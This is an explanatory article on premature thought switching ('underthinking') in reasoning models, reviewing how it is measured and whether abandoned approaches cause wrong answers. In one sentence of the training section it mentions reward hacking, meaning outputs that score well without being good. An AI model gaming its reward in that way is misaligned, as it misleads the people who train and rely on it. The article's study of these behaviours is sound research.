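# Premature thought switching and abandoned subgoals in reasoning models

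## What are reasoning traces, thoughts and subgoals?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words, and on a hard problem it seldom goes straight to the answer. The model starts on one approach, drops it, tries another, and sometimes comes back. Dropping an approach often makes sense because it has already failed, but sometimes the abandoned approach would have led to the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named the tendency to leave such approaches too early "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which studied traces from models in the QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 families. Most of the evidence since then also comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and from mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. How far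 these findings apply to other models and other kinds of work is largely an open question.

### How a model writes a trace

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes the question plus everything it has written so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

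$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'})}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before that position. The decoding program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose that after a line of algebra, the next token can only be "so", "alternatively" or "hmm", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The trace therefore switches to a new approach here on roughly one run in four, and on most runs it continues with the current one. A setting called temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "alternatively" falls to about 12%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling.

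The same model can finish an approach to a question on one run and drop it on the next. Lowering the logit of "alternatively" will make such drops rarer. A plan written at the start of a trace stays in the model's input for every later token, but nothing in the decoding procedure forces the model to follow it.

### Thoughts, switches, subgoals and plans

A thought is a stretch of a trace that pursues one approach. A thought switch is the point where the trace leaves one approach for another. An approach is viable as long as some continuation of it reaches a correct solution. A switch is premature if the abandoned approach was still viable, and justified if it was not. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, and counts the abandonment of a viable hypothesis even when the trace later returns to it.

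A subgoal is an intermediate result that the trace sets as a target on the way to the answer. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample phrase "To solve this, we first need to..." A plan is a statement, usually early in the trace, of the steps or subgoals that the rest of the trace is supposed to follow.

The 24 Game makes a convenient illustration. The player gets four numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Here is an invented trace for 3, 4, 5 and 7:

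> Start with 3 × 7 = 21. That leaves 4 and 5, and I still need 3. 5 − 4 = 1, 5 + 4 = 9, 5 × 4 = 20. None of those helps. **Alternatively**, 24 = 2 × 12, so I'll make a 2 first and then a 12. 7 − 5 = 2. Now I need 12 from 3 and 4. Hmm, that looks too restrictive. **Alternatively**, 5 × 7 = 35, and 35 − 3 × 4 = 23. Close, but no. Maybe there is no solution.

The switch away from 3 × 7 is justified because no combination of 21, 4 and 5 makes 24. The switch away from 7 − 5 is premature, since 3 × 4 = 12 and 2 × 12 = 24. The plan "I'll make a 2 first and then a 12" has two subgoals, and the trace reaches the 2 but abandons the 12.

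Both switches open with the same word and follow a complaint about the approach, so only the arithmetic distinguishes them. A program can work through all the arithmetic in a puzzle this small. Nobody has such a program for a half-finished proof, so Li and colleagues limit their method to tasks with checkable answers and a finite search space.

### Underthinking is not overthinking

Overthinking is needless work on a problem that the trace has already solved. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the standard example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model, "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The model reached the correct answer after 39 tokens, but its response ran to 901 tokens and contained 13 separate solutions, including conversions into binary and Roman numerals. On three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution had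 the correct answer in more than 92% of the responses that contained it anywhere.

The two habits change with difficulty in opposite ways. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 solution rounds on the easiest competition problems that Chen and colleagues gave it and 3.0 on the hardest, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts rises with difficulty. The habits also need different fixes. Chen and colleagues trained the model on streamlined versions of its own responses and cut its output on one test set by 48.6% without losing accuracy. This works when the extra text comes after the answer, but when a trace leaves a viable approach halfway, the model needs to work on that approach for longer.

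The boundary between underthinking and overthinking is not entirely clear. Li and colleagues classify continued searching after a correct, complete solution as underthinking, because the model abandons a solution that works. They note that the literature usually calls this overthinking.

### What training on final answers rewards

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained from a base model, a model trained only to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. One reward came from a program that compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. A second reward checked that the reasoning was inside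 the right pair of tags. Neither reward scored the individual steps. DeepSeek-AI left out process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution, because it had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking (outputs that score well without being good).

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

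$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Take 16 responses of which 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, spell out.

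If a trace drops two viable approaches and then succeeds with a third, the update reinforces the two switches as much as the successful approach. If a trace opens with a viable approach, abandons it and ends with a wrong answer, the update makes the viable opening less likely too. Some of these errors should average out over many samples, because a switch that usually does harm will appear more often in wrong responses. But this discourages premature switches only indirectly, and the reward does not distinguish them from justified ones.

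Liu and colleagues also found that the usual form of GRPO has a flaw that favours longer wrong responses. It divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong response of 1,000. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped growing longer during training. They measured length, not thought switches, so the flaw is at most a plausible contributor to the long, wandering wrong answers in which researchers look for underthinking.

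DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained in further stages. DeepSeek-AI began with thousands of example traces in a conversational style, then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example texts. It also trained smaller "distilled" models to imitate the traces of a larger one.

### Where switching comes from

DeepSeek-AI described an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero, a sudden rise in the use of "wait" when the model reconsidered a step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs of reconsideration. However, *Logic-RL* (2025) and *SRPO* (2025) report that signs of reflection increased gradually over training, not suddenly.

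Some models correct themselves even before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found a fair number of self-corrections in its responses. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also reports self-corrections in a much smaller base model, though at a far lower rate than in its distilled counterpart.

Base models differ a good deal, though. Gandhi and colleagues trained two of them with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game like the 24 Game but with a variable target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already backtracked, checked its results and set subgoals more often than Llama did. Llama caught up with Qwen when the researchers fine-tuned it on traces full of such behaviours before reinforcement learning, even when every trace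 ended in a wrong answer. When the example traces mixed four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common and subgoal-setting rarer, but subgoal-setting survived when the traces paired it with backtracking alone.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that did not use the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one model began using it. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, also from bases without "wait", 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, whose training stages are all public, the word went from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens during a middle stage whose data included reasoning traces. Some reinforcement learning recipes then multiplied that frequency.

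These results concern a word, but a model can change course without writing one that marks the change. Gandhi and colleagues observed this late in Qwen's training, when the model stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another.

Training may largely teach a model when to use each kind of reasoning step. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids in which the base model wrote the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers used its internal activations to identify what kind of step was due, such as backtracking or setting a subgoal, and steered the base model's activations towards that kind of step. With reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of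 the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model, compared with 11% for distilled models and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use steps the base model can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also reflect a weakness in their steering method, and all their accuracy tests were in mathematics.

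### How researchers find a switch

Four kinds of evidence are in use:

- **Switch words:** a program searches the trace for expressions such as "alternatively".
- **A language model's judgement:** another model reads the trace and marks where the approach changes. Wang and colleagues combined this with switch words, using Llama-3.3-70B to discard the cases where the word was only a turn of style.
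- **Spikes in uncertainty:** a program looks for points where the probabilities spread over many possible next tokens, so that the trace could go several ways.
- **Tracking of the solution state:** software records what the trace has established at each step and works out whether a correct solution is still within reach, as in *ARBOR*.

Only the last of these directly tests whether an approach was viable when the model abandoned it. Labels from judging models also need checking. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, and the rate of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to those labels. With one judging model's labels, the rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judging model's results were close to the experts'.

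### The test sets

Studies often use three collections of exam-style questions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 hard problems a year. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score on that year's paper, so researchers often pool several years. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. MATH-500 has 500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Good models now solve nearly all of them (Kou and colleagues measured 96.4% for the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B), and studies of underthinking tend to keep only the hardest level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

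The puzzles are easier for software to follow. They include the 24 Game and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grids in which clues determine, for instance, who lives in which house. In PlanBench, the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and each action has preconditions that earlier actions must have met.

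## How often do models drop an approach that would have worked?

The best-known estimate, from Wang and colleagues, is that more than 70% of wrong responses contain at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. They had two other models judge each thought, and the judges' errors alone could produce a figure that high. Methods that don't rely on a judge find that between about 7% and a third of wrong traces had already reached the right answer. These methods measure something narrower, because they leave out viable approaches that the model didn't finish.

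### Wrong responses contain more switches

Wang and colleagues released their study in January 2025 and published it at NeurIPS later that year. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and the full DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest level of MATH-500, on GPQA Diamond and on the AIME exams from 2022 to 2024. They also tested an earlier version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Preview, only on the mathematics problems, because its web interface allowed 50 messages a day.

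Their list of switch words came from responses by QwQ-32B-Preview, so it may fit R1 less well. It also misses unannounced switches.

On AIME 2024, wrong responses used on average 225% more tokens than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. If these are counts per response, wrong responses had 3.25 times the tokens and 5.18 times the switches, so they also switched more often per token. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-Math-72B, which don't write long reasoning traces, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

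A similar pattern appears outside mathematics. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the hypothesis that explains a body of evidence. Across eight language models, wrong traces backtracked and branched more than right ones around the middle of the trace. But they also contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, well before the extra switching and before the model had settled on any hypothesis.

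Changing course early is not in itself a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that, at middle levels of work on AIME problems, correct traces usually backtracked for the first time sooner than wrong ones. In one such group, the median first backtrack on the 2025 problems came after about 2,100 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. Backtracking in wrong traces was also more widespread and continued later.

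Frequent switching doesn't establish underthinking, because a model that doesn't understand a problem will also try one approach after another, and none of them may work. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the correct answer.

### Two models as judges

Wang and colleagues used two distilled versions of R1 as judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They gave each judge the problem, a single thought and the correct answer. They prompted it to check the thought and, if the thought could lead to the correct answer, to complete it without deviating. Each judge then rated its confidence out of 2. Wang and colleagues counted a thought as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

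By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. In more than half of them, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. A notable share of the first few thoughts passed, which is consistent with a model starting on a workable approach and then abandoning it.

A "correct" thought in this sense is close to a viable one, but the test depends on what the judge can complete. QwQ-32B-Preview might have failed to complete an approach that a 70-billion-parameter judge could complete when given the answer.

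### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues turned these judgements into a score that measures how much of each wrong response comes after the first correct thought:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i - C_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $C_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $C_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response contributes zero.

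Their worked example is a response by QwQ-32B-Preview with 25 thoughts. The problem gives two equations that resemble those of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). The model recognised this in its first thought and began a valid approach, which was to set the two expressions equal. That thought ended at token 411. The model then moved on, wrote another 7,270 tokens and finished with a guess. The score is

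$$\frac{7681 - 411}{7681} = 0.946$$

If the same response had stopped with a wrong guess at token 822, it would have scored 0.5, so the score depends heavily on how long the model keeps writing. It doesn't measure how many viable approaches the model drops or whether the model later returns to one.

The table gives the published scores, multiplied by 100, with each model's accuracy in brackets. A higher score means more underthinking.

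| Model | MATH-500, level 5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.4 (92.5%) | 58.8 (73.2%) | 37.0 (73.3%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 61.5 (83.6%) | – | 75.7 (46.7%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.2 (84.3%) | 48.3 (59.6%) | 65.0 (46.7%) |

DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on all three test sets, yet it has the worse score on two of them. This can happen because the score is calculated only from wrong responses. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong tend to be harder, and harder problems produce longer traces with more thoughts.

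A model can even get a worse (higher) underthinking score by making progress. If its trace on a hard problem contains no viable approach, the response contributes zero, as if there were no underthinking. A better model might find a viable approach to the same problem early on, drop it and still answer wrongly, and its response could then score 0.9.

R1's low score on AIME 2024 is also an average over only 8 wrong responses, since an accuracy of 73.3% on 30 problems means 22 right answers. Wang and colleagues later sampled 32 responses to each problem and reported a weighted score, in which right responses count as zero, of 40.6 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 14.6 for R1. Dividing by the share of responses that were wrong (61.7% and 26.2%) gives the average over wrong responses alone, about 66 and 56. R1 still does better, but its lead shrinks from 28 points to 10. Wang and colleagues suggested that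 R1 may be better suited to AIME problems, but much of the original difference may have been due to chance in those 8 responses.

### How far can the judges be trusted?

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on the final thought from each of QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems. They labelled a thought correct if the response was right and incorrect otherwise, and shortened the correct thoughts so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens. The judges correctly classified 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones, which means they accepted 10 incorrect thoughts as correct.

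That may be acceptable for a verdict on one thought. But the 70% figure counts a response as soon as any of its thoughts passes, and a long response gives the judges many chances to make a mistake. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten bad thoughts passes is

$$1 - \left(\frac{45}{55}\right)^{10} \approx 0.87$$

Six bad thoughts are enough for the probability to reach 70%, and with 25, as in the ellipse example, it is over 99%. These probabilities are calculated from the published error rate and are not results from the paper.

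The judges' errors are probably not fully independent. On some problems it may be easy to work backwards from the answer, so the judges pass many bad thoughts there and few elsewhere. If they passed either all the bad thoughts in a response or none of them, the chance of passing at least one would stay at 18% however long the response was. For ten bad thoughts, the chance probably lies somewhere between 18% and 87%. The 18% error rate is also uncertain, since a sample of 55 is compatible with anything from about 10% to 30%.

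The test may also have been easier than the real task. A bad final thought usually ends in a wrong answer, which the judge can compare with the correct one. But an early thought often stops before reaching an answer, and a judge that has the correct answer can fill in the missing steps itself.

On the other hand, some of the 55 "incorrect" final thoughts may have been viable approaches that failed because of an arithmetic error, in which case the judges were right to pass them. The judges also rejected 17% of the correct thoughts, so they must have missed some viable approaches.

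The 70% figure therefore can't show that most wrong responses contain a viable approach, though it doesn't rule that out. The finding that over half of wrong responses had more than 10% correct thoughts is no more reliable, because judges with this error rate would, on average, mark 18% of the thoughts as correct in a response that had none. If a response had ten bad thoughts, the error rate per thought would have to be about 1% to keep the chance of marking any of them as correct below one in ten.

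The underthinking score has the same problem. A response made up only of equally long bad thoughts contains no underthinking, but if errors are independent, its expected score would be 0.52 with ten thoughts and 0.78 with 25. The second score is higher than any in the table.

### Counting short thoughts

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, which is mainly about a remedy, measured underthinking without judging whether a thought was viable. Their "underthinking frequency" is the number of thoughts in a trace that are shorter than some threshold $L$:

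$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i(L), \qquad \lambda_i(L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |T_i| < L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the number of thoughts and $|T_i|$ is the length of thought $i$ in tokens. Zhang and colleagues found short thoughts in all six models they tested on AIME 2024. With a threshold of 100 tokens, the number of short thoughts rose with the difficulty of MATH-500 problems and was higher in wrong answers than in right ones.

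This measure avoids a judge's errors about viability, but it can't distinguish premature switches from justified ones. In the invented 24 Game trace for 3, 4, 5 and 7, all three thoughts are well under 100 tokens, so the frequency is 3, although the trace contains only one premature switch. A model that spots a dead end quickly scores worse than one that spends longer on it. The measure also misses viable approaches that the model drops after 500 tokens.

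The choice of threshold also matters. Zhang and colleagues show a response by DeepSeek-R1 with 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. A typical thought in that response would count under a threshold of 200 tokens but not under one of 100. The measure is also a total rather than a rate, so longer traces have more opportunities to add to it.

Models with a higher frequency were not consistently less accurate. QwQ-32B had the highest frequency of the six models, but it was also the most accurate of the five whose accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported, scoring 79.5% on AIME 2024. Among the distilled Qwen models, however, the smallest had both the highest frequency and the lowest accuracy.

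Two of their examples, both from QwQ-32B, show what a high count can leave out. On a geometry problem from AIME 2025, the model noticed in its first thought that the properties of the nine-point circle might help. It then switched to coordinates, went through 126 thoughts and 31,812 tokens, and gave a wrong answer. This looks like a real case of underthinking, since the nine-point circle does lead to a solution.

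The other problem asks how many values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted. The model wrote 198 thoughts and answered five, but the correct number is four. Its final solution contained all four correct values, plus 125 from (2 × 3 × 4 + 1) × 5, which moves the 1 ahead of the 5 even though the problem forbids rearranging. The visible mistake was breaking that rule, and the model had not dropped the approach that gave the right values.

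### How early does the first correct thought appear?

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another study of a remedy, examines where the first correct thought appears in Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2024. It reports that the model often reached a thought early in the trace that could lead to the correct answer, then switched thoughts many more times. It reports the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500.

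When a correct early thought is followed by many others, the model may have finished the approach, obtained the answer and kept checking it rather than switched prematurely. In an example from Peng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to find three coefficients, $p$, $q$ and $r$, whose correct values are 6, 31 and −1. The model was already testing $p = 6$ in its third thought, and by the tenth it was checking all three correct values. It reached its limit of 14,336 tokens in the eleventh thought without giving a final answer. Chen and colleagues would call most of this overthinking, although the response counts as a failure.

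For their training data, Peng and colleagues tested more directly whether a thought could lead to a correct answer. They split 1,051 Qwen3-8B samples on olympiad-level problems into 15,185 thoughts. They then gave the model the question and one of these thoughts, and had it continue to a final answer while making it almost impossible to generate words such as "wait", "but" and "however". They counted the thought as promising if the answer was correct.

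After they removed overly long cases, 1,757 thoughts remained, or 11.6% of the total. The shares for three other models were between 12% and 14%. These thoughts came from traces in general, not only from wrong ones, so they do not give a rate of premature switches. The test can also err in both directions:

- **It rejects some viable thoughts.** The model has to continue without the earlier part of the trace, on which the thought may depend, and it can hardly correct itself. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked at a sample of the rejected thoughts, it considered about 8% of them potentially viable.
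- **It accepts some thoughts that contribute nothing.** If a thought does little more than restate the problem, the model will succeed whenever it can solve the problem from the beginning.

Still, because so few thoughts are promising, the older judges' false passes could easily outnumber their true ones. If 11.6% of thoughts are viable, and a judge passes 82.9% of those and 18.2% of the rest, then about five in every eight thoughts it passes are bad. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different models and problems.

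### Wrong traces that had already reached the answer

Researchers can also interrupt a trace and have the model answer immediately. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, did this with two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems from the training set of MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. They split each trace into segments. After each segment, they inserted a sentence saying that the final answer had suddenly become clear, and sampled ten short completions. They used the share that contained the correct answer to estimate how likely the model was to be right if it stopped there.

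They then ended each trace where this estimate first reached their threshold of 100%, and removed segments that contributed nothing. This corrected 15.6% of the originally wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7.8% of those from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview.

These figures are far below 70%, but they come from a stricter test. A model that is only halfway through a viable approach usually can't give the answer on demand, so that trace doesn't count. An and colleagues also included wrong responses only from problems where all four samples were wrong, which selects for problems that are especially hard for the model. On puzzles where software can check every step, Li and colleagues found that between a sixth and a third of failing traces had contained a correct solution.

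Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) report smaller numbers in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, including one for a model released in 2026. Every 512 tokens, they started a separate branch in which the model had to stop reasoning and answer, while the original trace continued. They counted the traces that had the right answer at one of these checkpoints within the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. This happened in 3.8% of all DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B traces on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The model got 51.2% of the problems wrong, so these traces make up about 7% of its wrong ones.

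Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a model keeps a correct answer when it continues reasoning. They took 379 points at which the same 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem and ran four new continuations from each. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, the new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere.

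Qwen3.5-2B, the 2026 model, had the right answer early and then lost it in 1.9% of its traces on MATH-500 problems of levels 3 to 5 (95% interval 0.9% to 3.9%). The model is small and the problems are fairly easy. The checkpoints also detect only answers that the model can already state, so they miss any sound approach it drops halfway through.

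## Does switching approaches cause wrong answers?

Models switch approaches more often and make more mistakes on hard problems, so the extra switches in wrong responses could be a by-product of difficulty. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty by comparing different traces of the same question. Their experiments suggest that the text of an abandoned approach makes later errors more likely. They don't establish that leaving the approach does any harm, or separate premature switches from justified ones.

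### Comparing traces of the same question

Feng and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and two proprietary ones with readable traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. They used all of GPQA Diamond and 300 problems from HARP, a collection of US math competition problems, with 50 at each of six difficulty levels. Each model wrote 16 traces per question.

For each measure, such as length, they subtracted the question's average from the value for each trace. They did the same with correctness:

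$$\tilde m_{ij} = m_{ij} - \bar m_i, \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij} - \bar a_i$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the measure for trace $j$ of question $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the trace ended in the right answer and 0 if it didn't. If 12 of the 16 traces were right, the difference from the question's average correctness is +0.25 for each right trace and −0.75 for each wrong one. Feng and colleagues then correlated the two sets of differences, leaving out questions that a model always or never answered correctly, since these provide no comparison. A hard question makes all its traces longer, and subtracting the question's average removes that shared effect.

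For most models, longer traces on the same question were less accurate. Traces with a larger share of review, in which the model checks, restates or undoes earlier work, were also less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy.

### The failed-step fraction

A third measure predicted errors better than either length or review. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a graph, with one node for each reasoning step, and mark the nodes that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is

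$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

"Failed" here means abandoned, so a trace that contains an early error and never changes course can have a failed fraction of zero and still end in the wrong answer.

Among traces for the same question, those with a lower fraction were more often correct. This held for all ten models on both test sets. In mathematics, the relationship was clearest on the three hardest levels. On easier problems, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review.

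However, the fraction doesn't count switches. Suppose two traces each have 20 useful steps and two dead ends. If each dead end lasts two steps in the first trace and ten in the second, the fractions are 4/24 (0.17) and 20/40 (0.5). The first trace gets the better score because its dead ends are shorter, even though both traces abandon two approaches. A high fraction can therefore be a sign that the model switches too slowly.

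The comparison is also consistent with causation in the other direction. If a trace happens to start with a good approach, the model rarely needs to try another, which keeps the fraction low. If the model misreads the question in the first lines, it will probably run into dead ends and fail however it responds to them. The contradictions that *AbductionBench* found at the start of wrong traces fit this explanation.

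Evidence from later in the trace is similar. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that new hypotheses appeared on average 47% of the way through wrong traces, compared with 35% in right ones, and suggests that models may turn to speculation after earlier attempts fail. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, segments in the last twentieth of AIME 2024 traces had a nearly 10% chance of containing a substantial backtrack when the trace was wrong, and under 2% when it was right. A model that still has no satisfactory answer near the end would probably keep changing course.

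Temperature is another possible confound. Feng and colleagues sampled most models at four temperatures, which could affect both the number of dead ends and the number of errors. But temperature can't fully explain the link between the two, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at a single temperature and showed the same link.

### Choosing among 64 traces

To test whether the relationship was causal, Feng and colleagues first used the fraction to choose among finished traces. Each model wrote 64 traces for every problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and they took the answer from the trace with the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice, or about 1.5 to 4 of the 30 problems. Accuracy also rose for every model on GPQA Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review (the most review for Claude) usually helped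 less.

These gains are useful, especially as Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the failed steps without seeing the correct answers. Feng and colleagues call them causal evidence because accuracy rose when they changed the rule for choosing an answer. But that rule only selects among finished traces, so the gains don't show that a rejected trace would have reached the right answer if the model had abandoned fewer approaches. Selecting traces with fewer abandoned approaches may raise accuracy even if preventing the model from abandoning approaches would not.

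When Feng and colleagues repeated the test on HARP, accuracy fell to zero if they chose the shortest Qwen traces or those with the least review. They suspect that Qwen's training had included many of the HARP problems.

### Deleting an abandoned branch

Their second test changed the traces themselves. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified where each abandoned branch began. For the first and last such branch in a trace, they prepared three versions:

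- the trace up to the end of the branch
- the trace up to the point just before the branch
- the trace up to the point just before the branch, plus a short summary of it

The model then continued each version eight times. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
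| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deletion raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four rows, the summary preserved more than 80% of that gain, so the model could usually be told about the failed attempt without losing much accuracy. The exception was the first branch in GPT-oss 120B's traces, where the summary preserved only about a sixth of the gain.

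Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning, even after the model has backtracked. This is much stronger evidence than the selection test because every version has the same question and opening. However, they edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer.

### Would restarting have helped anyway?

Some improvement is guaranteed when a model retries a trace that failed, which explains why up to 28% of continuations succeeded with the branch still in place. Both versions received new continuations, so retrying alone can't explain the difference between them. But the version without the branch also restarted from an earlier point, which tends to be a better place to restart in traces selected for failure.

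Let $V(x)$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from text $x$. The model may write various next stretches $b$, so

$$V(x) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, V(x, b)$$

A model's expected accuracy before it writes a stretch of reasoning equals its expected accuracy afterward, averaged over everything it might write in that stretch. If researchers selected traces without regard to whether the answers were right, deleted the stretch, and had the model continue from that point with the same sampling settings, accuracy should not improve on average.

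Deleting text from failed traces can raise the success rate even if none of that text was an abandoned branch, because failed traces are more likely to contain reasoning that lowered the chance of success. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at some point in a trace, and its next stretch of reasoning is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. Out of ten traces, on average, five take the better stretch and one of them fails, while five take the worse stretch and four fail. The worse stretch therefore appears in four of the five failed traces. Across those five, continuing from after the stretch succeeds 32% of the time on average, while continuing from before it succeeds 50% of the time, so deleting the stretch produces a gain of 18 points.

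The gain is still real in the sense that the deleted text gave the model a worse chance of answering correctly than what it would typically have written instead. But in a trace known to have failed, the same could be true of a confidently stated calculation with an unnoticed mistake.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could take the same wrong traces, remove a stretch of ordinary reasoning similar in position and equal in length to the abandoned branch, and have the model continue from where that stretch began. If this helped as much as removing an abandoned branch, the benefit would come from going back to an earlier point. If removing abandoned branches helped more, that would suggest they do particular harm. Running both deletions on a random sample of right and wrong traces would also avoid the bias of studying only failures.

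The published results contain a hint of what such a control might find. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 20.9% of the time when continuing from just after the first abandoned branch, and 23.8% when continuing from just before the last. For GPT-oss 120B, the figures were 28.1% and 27.3%. If selection had lowered the value of all text equally, the reasoning between these points should also have reduced accuracy, but it apparently did little harm. This favours Feng and colleagues' interpretation. However, some traces may have had only one abandoned branch, in which case the second point came before the first abandoned branch. Such traces would raise the second figure for each model and could hide a decline in traces with more than one.

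### What an abandoned branch leaves behind

Even a perfect control for selection would not show that premature switches cause errors, because the failed-step fraction counts all abandoned branches the same way, and the deletion experiment would remove any of them, whether or not the approach was viable.

The natural way to test whether leaving a viable approach does harm is to keep the unfinished work and have the model continue it. Feng and colleagues instead removed both the work and the reason for leaving it. The version that kept the branch also ended where the branch did, so some continuations may have stayed with the failing approach for longer, in which case the problem would be too little switching.

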